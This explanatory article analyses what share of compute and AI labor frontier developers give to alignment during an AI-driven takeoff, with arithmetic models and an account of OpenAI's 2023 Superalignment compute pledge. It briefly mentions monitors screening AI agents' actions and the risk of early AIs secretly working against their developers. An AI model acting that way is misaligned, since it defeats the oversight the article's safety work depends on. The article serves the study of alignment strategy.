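# The share of AI labor and compute given to alignment during rapid AI-driven progress

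## What is being divided, and how is a safety share counted?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known), do this work alongside a much larger effort to make their systems more capable. Both efforts use compute, meaning the chips a company can use and the time they run. Both also increasingly use AI labor, meaning work by AI systems on research tasks that people used to do, such as writing code or running experiments.

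A developer has to decide how much of its compute and AI labor goes to alignment. The decision may matter most during a takeoff, when AI systems do most of the research that produces the next AI systems and progress speeds up as a result. People who argue about the decision usually express the share as a percentage, which is hard to interpret because they use different totals and disagree about which work counts as alignment.

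### What the chips do

Developers count compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Since a company uses several generations of chip at once, analysts convert them all into a common unit, often the "H100-equivalent", named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sorts a developer's GPU-hours by purpose. Some go to inference, which means running the finished model to answer customers' questions. Some run safeguard classifiers, which check customers' requests for misuse. A large part goes to research and development, and the rest is idle because chips break down, wait as spares or have only just arrived. In the proposal's example of an invented company, serving customers takes 19 percent, safeguard classifiers 4, research that improves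 capabilities 64, other research 4, and idle chips 7. The last 2 percent is customer traffic that the company later trains on, which Dean and Larsen add to the capability side for a total of 66.

Giant training runs, in which chips adjust a new model's parameters on a huge body of data, use a surprisingly small part of research compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind the models it released. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments to test ideas, synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and basic research. This is an outsider's estimate for one company in one year, but it suggests that most research compute goes to trial and error.

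Developers also spend compute on monitoring their own systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal research platform in August 2026. A monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out, making more than a billion decisions that month. Whether such monitoring counts as safety spending depends on the accounting method, which can change the total considerably. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, adding the safeguard classifiers to the non-capability research would double the figure from 4 percent to 8 percent, even though the compute would be used as before.

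### When agents do the research

When people did all the research, labor and compute were separate budgets: a company paid its researchers and bought chips for them to use. An AI agent is a model that works through a long task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. It draws no salary, and its cost is the compute that runs it. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that carrying out the work now takes almost no human time, though it still uses compute.

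An Anthropic experiment gives a price for some alignment labor. The company gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is how much a method recovers of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in about a week. The agents recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so alignment research in general may not cost $22 an hour. But the experiment shows that a developer can now get some additional alignment labor by reassigning compute.

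AI agents doing research need chips for their experiments as well as chips to run on. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company in 2027 would use only 5 to 10 percent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 percent for the experiments those researchers order. If that is roughly right, a company could give half of its AI labor to alignment and still leave alignment research short of compute by keeping the experiment budget for capability work.

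*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives the reason to expect AI labor to grow so fast. It measures AI research effort as roughly the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 percent a year. Each year, the chips available to run models multiply by about 2.5 and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold, so the number of such models that can run at once multiplies by about 25 a year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI effort is tiny beside human effort. Once the two are equal, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate, and the paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress could fit into a decade. The argument depends on the trends continuing up to that point and past it,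 and slow physical experiments would hold back some fields more than others.

Better models are also better at AI research, so they help produce still better models. From here on, "the takeoff period" means the time when AI does most AI research. It begins when AI automates coding and ends when AI systems are better than the top human experts.

How near is it? The best evidence comes from one company, Anthropic:

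- By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.
- In August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, against less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint. To lead, on this scale, is to complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic made the measurement itself, from its own work records, and found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy.
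- In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

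The METR finding is the most telling of the three because it concerns the speed of progress rather than the amount of code, but it is also the hardest to check. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it called that number very uncertain, and thought the true acceleration might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic could redact confidential material, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, so the takeoff period had probably not begun there by the autumn of 2026, but AI already accounted for a good part of the pace of progress.

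### Alignment, safety and capability research

The weak-supervisor experiment is alignment research because its purpose is to find a way to get a strong model to do what its overseers want. Companies usually report safety research, a wider category that includes alignment, interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it produces its outputs) and evaluation. Testing before release whether a model can break into a computer network is safety research, though it doesn't change the model's goals. The alignment share is therefore at most the published safety share, and could be much smaller.

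Capability research makes models more able. A plain example is speeding up training code, which gets more training out of the same chips. In a standard test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

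Plenty of work could count as either alignment or capability work. For example, companies commonly train a model on people's ratings of its answers so that it learns to follow instructions. This is alignment, since the model ends up closer to doing what people ask. But a model that follows instructions also finishes more tasks and sells better, and the company would do the training for that reason alone. One could reasonably assign the whole cost to either category. Dean and Larsen would count it as capability work, as they do anything with a positive effect on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err toward counting work as capabilities.

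### A percentage of what?

Suppose a lab uses 60 percent of its GPU-hours for research and 5 percent of those research hours for safety. Safety then gets 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 percent, of all the lab's GPU-hours. The lab could truthfully report its safety share as 5 percent of research compute or 3 percent of total compute.

The lab can also announce other shares. Suppose that AI agents use 6 million of the research GPU-hours, including 1.2 million on safety projects. Suppose also that 150 of the lab's 1,000 technical staff work on safety, a GPU-hour costs $3, and each employee costs $80,000 a month.

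| Total | Size in one month | Safety's part | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 100 million GPU-hours | 3 million | 3% |
| Research compute | 60 million GPU-hours | 3 million | 5% |
| Money (compute and pay) | $380 million | $21 million | 5.5% |
| Technical staff | 1,000 people | 150 | 15% |
| AI labor (compute that runs research agents) | 6 million GPU-hours | 1.2 million | 20% |

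Only the total differs between the rows, and the top and bottom rows are nearly a factor of seven apart. The choice of total also affects a real lab's figures. Mint reported that, for one week in July 2026, Anthropic put safety at about 6 percent of its research compute and about 12 percent of the compute in AI-driven research.

The safety share can also change when the amount of safety work doesn't. If customers ask for more and the lab shifts 20 million GPU-hours from capability research to serving them, safety's 3 million GPU-hours rise from 5 to 7.5 percent of research but remain 3 percent of the total. If the lab instead rents another 100 million GPU-hours only to serve customers, safety falls to 1.5 percent of the total but remains 5 percent of research.

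Research compute is a better total than all compute for judging whether alignment keeps pace with capability, because most of the compute customers use does not make the next model stronger. Alignment's share of staff was informative when people did the research, but it becomes less so as agents take over more tasks. Its share of AI labor will matter more as that happens, but only when considered alongside the experiment compute that comes with that labor. Its share of all compute instead measures how much the company is giving up.

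### Chips on a date, chip-hours over a year

A developer's compute can mean a stock, the chips it has on a given date, or a flow, the GPU-hours it uses over a period. When the stock is growing fast, its size on one date is a poor guide to the flow over a year. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI worked out OpenAI's stock from the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents, which the company had disclosed. Capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, or about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Electrical capacity tripled each year, while computing power grew about fourfold because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Spending reflects the flow, and media reports put OpenAI's cloud bill at $16 billion for 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would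 spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

A safety team that had 100,000 of those H100-equivalents throughout 2025 would have held 25 percent of the company's stock on January 1 and just under 6 percent on December 31. If the stock grew at a constant percentage rate in between, the team would have used about 11 percent of the year's GPU-hours. To convert a promise of chips into GPU-hours, one also needs its duration, since 10,000 chips give about 88 million GPU-hours over a year and about 7 million over a month.

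The same growth means that a fixed amount of compute becomes a smaller share over time. With compute quadrupling every year, a team that starts with 10 percent and keeps the same chips has 2.5 percent after one year and about 0.6 percent after two. To stay at 10 percent, it needs four times its original compute after one year and sixteen times after two, and it must have something useful to do with it. A human team would have trouble growing its experiments that fast. Agents make it easier, because running them is itself a way to use compute.

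A safety team's AI labor can grow even if its compute stays constant. If the cost of running a model of given ability falls tenfold a year, the figure in Forethought's paper, a safety team with the same chips could run ten times as many AI researchers of the same ability after one year. The company, with four times the chips, could run forty times as many as before.

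## Why might the share decide whether alignment keeps up?

Cheaper AI labor helps capability researchers as much as it helps the safety team, and capability research also gets most of the new chips. We can tell whether alignment is keeping up only by comparing what the two efforts have achieved by the time a dangerous level of capability arrives.

### The arithmetic

As an illustration, suppose that reaching some dangerous level of capability takes C units of research, and that working out how to align systems of that level takes W units. A unit is a fixed amount of research effort, such as a thousand researcher-years of human or AI work plus the compute for its experiments. The developer puts a constant fraction s of its research into alignment and the rest into capability.

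The dangerous level arrives when capability research has added up to C. Since capability gets a fraction 1 − s of the total, the developer has by then done C/(1 − s) units of research altogether, and alignment has received C·s/(1 − s) of them. Alignment keeps up if this is at least W. Solving for the share gives:

s ≥ W/(W + C)

A share of 5 percent yields about 0.05 units of alignment work per unit of capability work, 20 percent yields 0.25, and 33 percent yields about 0.5. Going from 5 to 20 percent quadruples the share but gives almost five times as much alignment work by the time the developer reaches the level, because capability research also slows down a little. The last column of the table compares the developer's arrival time with that of a developer with equal resources that does no alignment work.

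| Alignment work needed per unit of capability work (W/C) | Smallest share that keeps up | Time to reach the level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 1.05 times as long |
| 0.25 | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 10 | 91% | 11 times |

Writers on AI safety call the ratio W/C a safety tax, so a tax of 100 percent is a share of 50 percent. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the tax as changing with capability. Some safety problems have a solution that takes little effort to apply once found, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, such as computer security, need new work with every advance in the technology. Most probably fall in between, needing a large effort at some point and a small permanent one after it. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat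 beyond the best humans.

If the tax has a peak, a developer must meet the threshold at every capability level, and a share that is high enough on average can still be too low at some levels. Suppose capability takes 1 unit of work and alignment takes 0.5, but nine tenths of the alignment work only becomes possible during the last tenth of the capability work. The developer then needs to give alignment 33 percent of its research on average, but 82 percent during the last tenth, when it has 0.45 units of alignment work to do alongside 0.1 units of capability work.

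### Why speed cancels out

The threshold does not depend on time. Suppose two developers each give 20 percent of their research to alignment and the rest to capabilities, and a dangerous capability level takes 400 units of capability research to reach. The first developer does 100 units of research a year and reaches that level in five years. The second does 1,000 units a year and reaches it in six months. Each has done 100 units of alignment work by the time it reaches the level.

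If AI speeds up capability research tenfold and the safety team works as before, the team gets a tenth as much done before each capability level arrives. It falls behind because its share of the research has shrunk. This is surprising because people tend to picture the safety team as a fixed group of humans. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, describes the extreme case, in which very large numbers of capable AIs push capabilities forward while safety has only human labor.

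*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that speed itself is harmful. If development goes twice as fast, AI systems of any given ability are the best available for half as long, so they have half the time to contribute to safety research. The argument holds if the amount of safety work per month stays the same. But if development is twice as fast because the developer has twice the labor, and the share going to safety stays the same, then twice the safety labor works for half the time and the total doesn't change. The paper's better argument is that competition pulls human and AI labor away from safety, which lowers the share.

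Google DeepMind's plan depends to some extent on AI speeding up safety work enough to offset faster AI progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not assume any limit on how fast progress could be in calendar time. It accepts that acceleration could leave people very little time to notice new problems, and proposes that AI may have to take on more of the safety tasks.

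### Work that AI cannot speed up

The cancellation happens only if alignment research speeds up as much as capability research does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the general point with a thought experiment. If every process in history had run ten times faster, the same events would have happened in a tenth of the time, with the same outcome. But people don't think or learn ten times faster, so a century of technological progress in a decade would be like living through the century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

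Suppose alignment also requires people to study the systems for one year, and no amount of AI labor can shorten this. The slower developer has five years, so the requirement barely affects it. The faster one has only six months. To take a year instead, it must cut capability research to 40 percent of its effort, and the other 60 percent would do six times as much alignment work as it needs. In this case, a bigger alignment share helps mainly by delaying capability progress.

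Human judgment could be the bottleneck in alignment research for a long time. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that research is especially hard to evaluate when nobody can test it by experiment or check it formally. Alignment methods that rely on human supervisors may also run out of people able to supervise. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives the example of AIs writing huge programs in programming languages they invented, where a person has to decide whether one line makes the program insecure.

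Even where AI does all the work, it may speed up capability research first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer signals of success and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on only about a week of thinking, by its author's account, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly suggests that safety research may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure.

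The formula can account for this. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive and alignment research only twice as productive, each unit of alignment effort achieves a fifth as much relative to capability effort, so the developer needs five times the ratio of alignment to capability effort. If a 20 percent share was enough before, the threshold rises to 56 percent. A productivity gap this large would matter more than most of the differences in share that companies and critics argue about.

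*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, rejects the assumption that alignment research is held back by a lack of capable AI and will therefore speed up as AI improves. If the paper is right, alignment needs something other than labor, and no share of AI labor can substitute for it.

### Work done beforehand

The illustration so far starts with no alignment work done. If people have already done A units of useful alignment work, only W − A remains, and the threshold falls to (W − A)/(W − A + C). For example, if alignment needs half as much work as capability and half of that alignment work is already done, the required share drops from 33 to 20 percent.

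Early human work on alignment may be tiny, though, when measured in hours against what AIs could do later. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* estimates that if a cautious developer stopped advancing capabilities and ran its existing AIs on alignment instead, each month of its lead over competitors would be equal to 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months, or about 19,000 researcher-years. A field of 1,000 people would need almost 19 years to do as much work. The estimate uses 2023 hardware figures and an exchange rate between model output and researcher time that its author "more-or-less made up", so only its rough size is meaningful.

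Early work can still matter a great deal if it makes later work easier to hand over to AIs. The same essay suggests that much of the value of early work may come from learning enough about the problem to give AIs well-defined tasks once they are available. It also predicts that how much work AIs can safely do will depend on how well developers have prepared. In the formula, this preparation lowers W by much more than the hours people put into it. But Cotton-Barratt notes that researchers may be unable to start some kinds of alignment work until AI reaches a particular level.

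### Diminishing returns

Ten thousand researchers rarely make ten times the progress of one thousand, because they duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. A common model of this has progress grow as the square root of effort. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of agreements to restrain AI, assumes this for capability research, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability.

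If alignment research follows the same rule, raising its share from 5 to 20 percent doubles alignment progress per month. Capability research also slows slightly, so alignment progress per unit of capability progress rises about 2.2 times, compared with almost five times in the simple arithmetic. Total compute still cancels out, provided the square root applies to both kinds of research.

With diminishing returns, closing a shortfall takes a larger increase in alignment's share. Suppose a developer gives alignment 20 percent and alignment makes half the progress it needs. The developer would have to raise the share to 33 percent under the simple arithmetic, or to 50 percent with square-root returns. If alignment were making a quarter of the progress it needs, those figures would be 50 and 80 percent. But diminishing returns also mean that a small share produces more progress than its size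 suggests. With square-root returns, a 5 percent share produces 22 percent of the alignment progress that the whole company could make if it did nothing else.

### Trading share for time

A developer that wants more alignment work can raise alignment's share or take longer. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that a developer's compute doubles every six months, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute grew from mid-2025 to mid-2026. At that rate, a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much compute after six months and four times as much after twelve. Raising the share from 5 to 20 percent today therefore gives alignment as much compute as a 5 percent share would provide a year from now. Raising it to 10 percent is equivalent to waiting six months, and raising it to 100 percent is equivalent to waiting only about 26 months.

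Waiting has this value only if capability research stops in the meantime. If it continues, the safety team and everyone else will have four times as much compute after a year, and the safety team's share will be unchanged.

To hold capability still, a developer has to pause, and simple arithmetic shows how much delay that adds. A developer with constant compute that gives alignment 5 percent might reach the dangerous level in 12 months. If it gave alignment 20 percent from the start, it would get there after 14¼ months. If it instead kept to 5 percent, stopped just short of the dangerous level, and put all its research into alignment for 2¼ months, it would finish on the same day with the same amount of alignment work done.

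Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that a developer can choose how much of its AI labor goes into making better AI, anywhere from nearly 100 percent, which is the default, to 0 percent, which is a pause. She also thought AI labor would be most useful just before AI becomes uncontrollable.

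The two plans produce different amounts of alignment progress once returns diminish. With square-root returns on both sides, the developer that gives 20 percent throughout arrives after about 13 months, and has made some 55 percent more alignment progress than one that gives 5 percent and then pauses until the same date, because the pause puts too much effort into too short a time. This calculation leaves out some advantages of pausing late, when the developer has more compute, better AIs to do the research, and more knowledge of the systems it has to align. Which plan is better depends on how fast returns diminish compared with how fast the AIs improve.

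Cutting capability research may also slow AI progress less than one would guess. In Gan's scenario, an 18-month takeoff lasts only about four months longer if the developer halves the share of compute that goes to capability research. Growing compute and diminishing returns both limit the slowdown.

### Relative returns to labor

Everything above takes W and C as given, but nobody knows either. Whether alignment keeps up depends on how far a given amount of thinking advances alignment research compared with capability research. An AI company could have millions of AI researchers and still fall behind on alignment if the next step in capability takes them a week and the matching step in alignment takes them a year.

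Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* makes a version of this argument for the point at which people let AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors. It compares the research needed to keep systems of a given ability aligned and competent enough to continue the job with the research needed to reach that ability. The ratio of the first to the second might be negligible if someone has already found a method that works at any scale, or it might be 10, which corresponds to a share of 91 percent. The full requirement is larger, because the comparison leaves out the work of making sure that the first AIs are not secretly working against their developers.

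Redwood Research expects this kind of alignment work to gain more from extra thinking, relative to extra compute, than capability research does. If so, alignment gets easier relative to capability research as AI labor becomes abundant and chips for experiments remain scarce. Redwood currently guesses that, if the handover starts well, the AIs have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rivals. The guess is tentative and depends heavily on the good start. On the other hand, capability research may become productive first because its results are easier to measure. Both could be true at different times, with capability research ahead early in the takeoff and alignment catching up once AIs can judge difficult research for themselves.

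The share matters least when capability researchers need little labor to get through the dangerous stretch. Suppose alignment needs 100,000 researcher-years regardless. If the stretch takes capability researchers a million researcher-years, a 9 percent share for alignment is enough. If it takes them 100,000, alignment needs 50 percent, and if it takes them 10,000, it needs 91 percent. In that last case, a 5 percent share gives alignment about 530 researcher-years and a 20 percent share gives it 2,500, which is only 2.5 percent of the requirement. A breakthrough that lets AIs become far more capable with little further research would produce this situation. Cotra said that using AIs to make AI safe needs a window of at least about six months, and that it fails if the passage to superintelligence takes days or weeks, when the developer would probably not notice in time.

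However, W and C probably aren't independent. If small experiments don't predict well how large models behave, both alignment and capabilities research go slowly, so the same share gives alignment more labor when it needs more. This would keep the ratio W/C steadier than either number alone. The worst exception would be if AIs could discover a simple principle of intelligence mostly by thinking, which would make C small but do little to reduce W. A developer that expected such a discovery would gain more by stopping before it than by giving alignment any plausible share afterwards.

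## What happened to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of its compute?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it had disbanded the team at the center of the pledge, and people familiar with the team's work told reporters that the team had never received close to that share. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was keeping the commitment. Both claims could be true, because the company did not make clear in 2023 which total the 20 percent referred to or which work would count toward it.

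### The announcement

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post about its new Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company explained that the usual ways of aligning a model depend on human supervision, and that people would not be able to supervise a superintelligence reliably. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

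The team planned to get most of its alignment labor from AI. It would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up the work. To build that researcher, the team would look for a way to train models on tasks that people find hard to evaluate, using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would search automatically for bad behavior in the resulting model and for signs of trouble in its internals. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its methods caught them.

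The plan needed far more compute at the end than at the beginning, because the team hoped to eventually run a large number of automated researchers.

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the post. In the opening lines, it wrote that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which reads like a budget for the team. Further down, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, which is a budget for a problem that several teams might work on. It called the new team its chief bet in basic research and added that it expected many teams to contribute.

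Both versions limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", under a headline that described this as a fifth of the company's compute power. Leike also left out the limit when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

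### How much compute was it?

The limit would have made no difference if OpenAI's compute had stayed the same size. But if its compute triples every year for four years, by July 2027 it will be 81 times as large as in July 2023, and a fifth of the 2023 amount will be about 0.25 percent of the total. The real growth may have been faster. Four years at the fourfold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimated for 2024 and 2025 would leave 0.08 percent.

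The pledge covered only OpenAI's 2023 compute and did not specify how much of it alignment would get each year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quotes a source familiar with the team's work who said there was never a clear metric for the 20 percent. OpenAI did not tell the team whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

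The first two of these differ by a factor of four. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023, giving alignment 20 percent each year would mean 200 chips for four years, or 800 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip running for a year). Giving it 5 percent each year would mean 50 chips for four years, or 200 chip-years, which is 20 percent of what the 1,000 chips can do in one year.

The table compares these readings with the one many readers have in mind, that OpenAI pledged a fifth of all the compute it would have. Its figures are based on OpenAI's compute tripling smoothly every year, which means the company uses about 73,000 chip-years in all.

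| Reading of the pledge | Chip-years for alignment, 2023–2027 | Share of all compute over the four years | Share in July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 14,600 | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 compute each year | 800 | 1.1% | 0.25% |
| 5% of the 2023 compute each year | 200 | 0.27% | 0.06% |
| 2% of the 2023 compute for three years, then 14% | 200 | 0.27% | 0.17% |

The top reading provides 73 times as much compute as the bottom two. The last schedule suits the team's plan in one respect, because it saves most of the compute for when automated researchers might exist. But by then the team would have 140 of the company's 81,000 chips, which would be hard to call a vast amount of compute.

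Rough estimates of OpenAI's actual compute lead to a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and it probably had fewer in July. A fifth of 100,000, running for four years, comes to 80,000 chip-years. The 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do that much work in about 17 days, or in a little over four days on the "5 percent a year" reading. The pledged amount could be several times larger, because "secured" might include chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not yet received. The post doesn't give a figure for secured compute, so outsiders cannot settle this.

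OpenAI also did not commit to any schedule within the four years. Read literally, the pledge allows the company to give alignment almost no compute until the spring of 2027 and then provide the full amount in a few weeks.

### Refused requests

About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never had anything close to the promised 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

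OpenAI reassessed each group's compute budget every quarter, and the team's regular allocation was far below the pledge. Between these reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute. According to the sources, OpenAI's leadership routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

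The team's refused requests for more compute are better evidence of a shortage than its small budget, since a newly formed group of about 25 people could easily have used little compute because it had no good experiments to run. One source said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, the problem that Anthropic later gave to its Claude agents. This evidence shows that the team could have used more compute than it had, but not that it could have made good use of a full 20 percent.

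The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. In November 2023 Sutskever and other members of OpenAI's board voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said that getting compute became harder after this, while one said that the problems went back to the team's beginning. The sources also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its allocation. If they were right, the team's share depended heavily on who argued for it inside OpenAI, and the public pledge had little influence.

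All of them spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or equity, and some may have had grievances. But their account agrees with what Leike wrote under his own name after resigning, that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OODA Loop also reported a team member's claim that OpenAI had often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be fully independent.

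### The end of the team

Sutskever's departure became public on May 14, 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike resigned the same week. That Friday he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

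Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and described an approach to safety that put much more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was then developing than on theoretical ways of making far more powerful future models safe. That priority is reasonable to defend, since researchers learn a lot from systems they can examine. But the 2023 pledge was for the Superalignment team's work, which was to prepare for systems that nobody could examine yet.

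OpenAI said that it had folded the team's researchers into its wider research organization, and some thought that ending the team might help. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the idea seriously while granting that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Alignment researchers who work beside the people training the strongest models may get earlier access to those models and more influence over how the company trains them. But the change made the share harder to measure, because researchers spread across a company have no team budget to compare with a promise.

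Many of OpenAI's safety researchers also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a person across most tasks) and only about 16 remained by August. This is one former employee's count, but if it is about right, OpenAI also had far fewer people who could use a large block of alignment compute.

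### Was the pledge for the team or for safety in general?

In July 2024 Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. In the letter, which Schatz's office released, they asked whether the company would honor its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research, and for the actual percentage if it would not.

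Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered on July 31. He wrote that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported. He added that OpenAI had meant the 20 percent from the start to cover safety work in every part of the company, and not only the work of a single team. Because he had answered yes to the senators' first question, he did not have to give a percentage. The next day, in an X post that NDTV reproduced, Altman wrote that safety work throughout OpenAI would get "at least 20% of the computing resources".

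| Statement | Share | Of which total | For what | Over how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the July 2023 post | 20% | compute "secured to date" | the new team's effort | none given |
| Body of the July 2023 post | 20% | compute "secured to date" | superintelligence alignment, by many teams | four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | at least 20% | compute OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | several years |
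| Altman's post, August 2024 | at least 20% | "the computing resources" | safety efforts across the company | none given |

Taken literally, Altman's wording is the most ambitious of the four, because it no longer limits the total to 2023. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth of OpenAI's compute was about 80,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, compared with at most about 20,000 in July 2023. But Altman presented his sentence as a repeat of what OpenAI had said the previous July. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* gave the commitment as "up to 20%", which turns a minimum into a maximum.

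Kwon was partly right about the original wording. In the body of the 2023 post, OpenAI committed the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and wrote that it expected many teams to work on it. People who read the pledge as the Superalignment team's own budget were relying on the post's opening lines and, apparently, on what members of the team believed they had been promised.

But the problem in the post was superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work came on top of its existing work on making current models such as ChatGPT safer and on misuse, disinformation, bias and other risks. The company would have had little reason to make that distinction if the 20 percent was meant to cover both. The pledge is best read as 20 percent of the 2023 compute for work on aligning superintelligence, whichever team did it.

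Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends heavily on which reading is right. If all safety work counts, testing models before release, filtering harmful requests and training ChatGPT to refuse them might all qualify, and OpenAI would do much of that anyway to sell its products. At the end of 2025, a fifth of the 2023 chips would have been about 1.2 percent of OpenAI's compute. So if safety work of every kind used 1.2 percent, Kwon's statement would hold even on the "20 percent each year" reading, without OpenAI giving any extra chips to superintelligence alignment. Kwon's assurance may well have been accurate, but the senators could learn very little from it about alignment's share of compute.

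### The figure of 1 to 2 percent

For two years, no figure for the Superalignment team's actual share was public. In 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman based on internal documents, including memos by Sutskever. Tech Brew, summarizing the article, reported that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. The summary doesn't include who supplied the figure, what exactly it was a percentage of, or whether OpenAI disputed it, so the figure is weaker evidence than its precision suggests.

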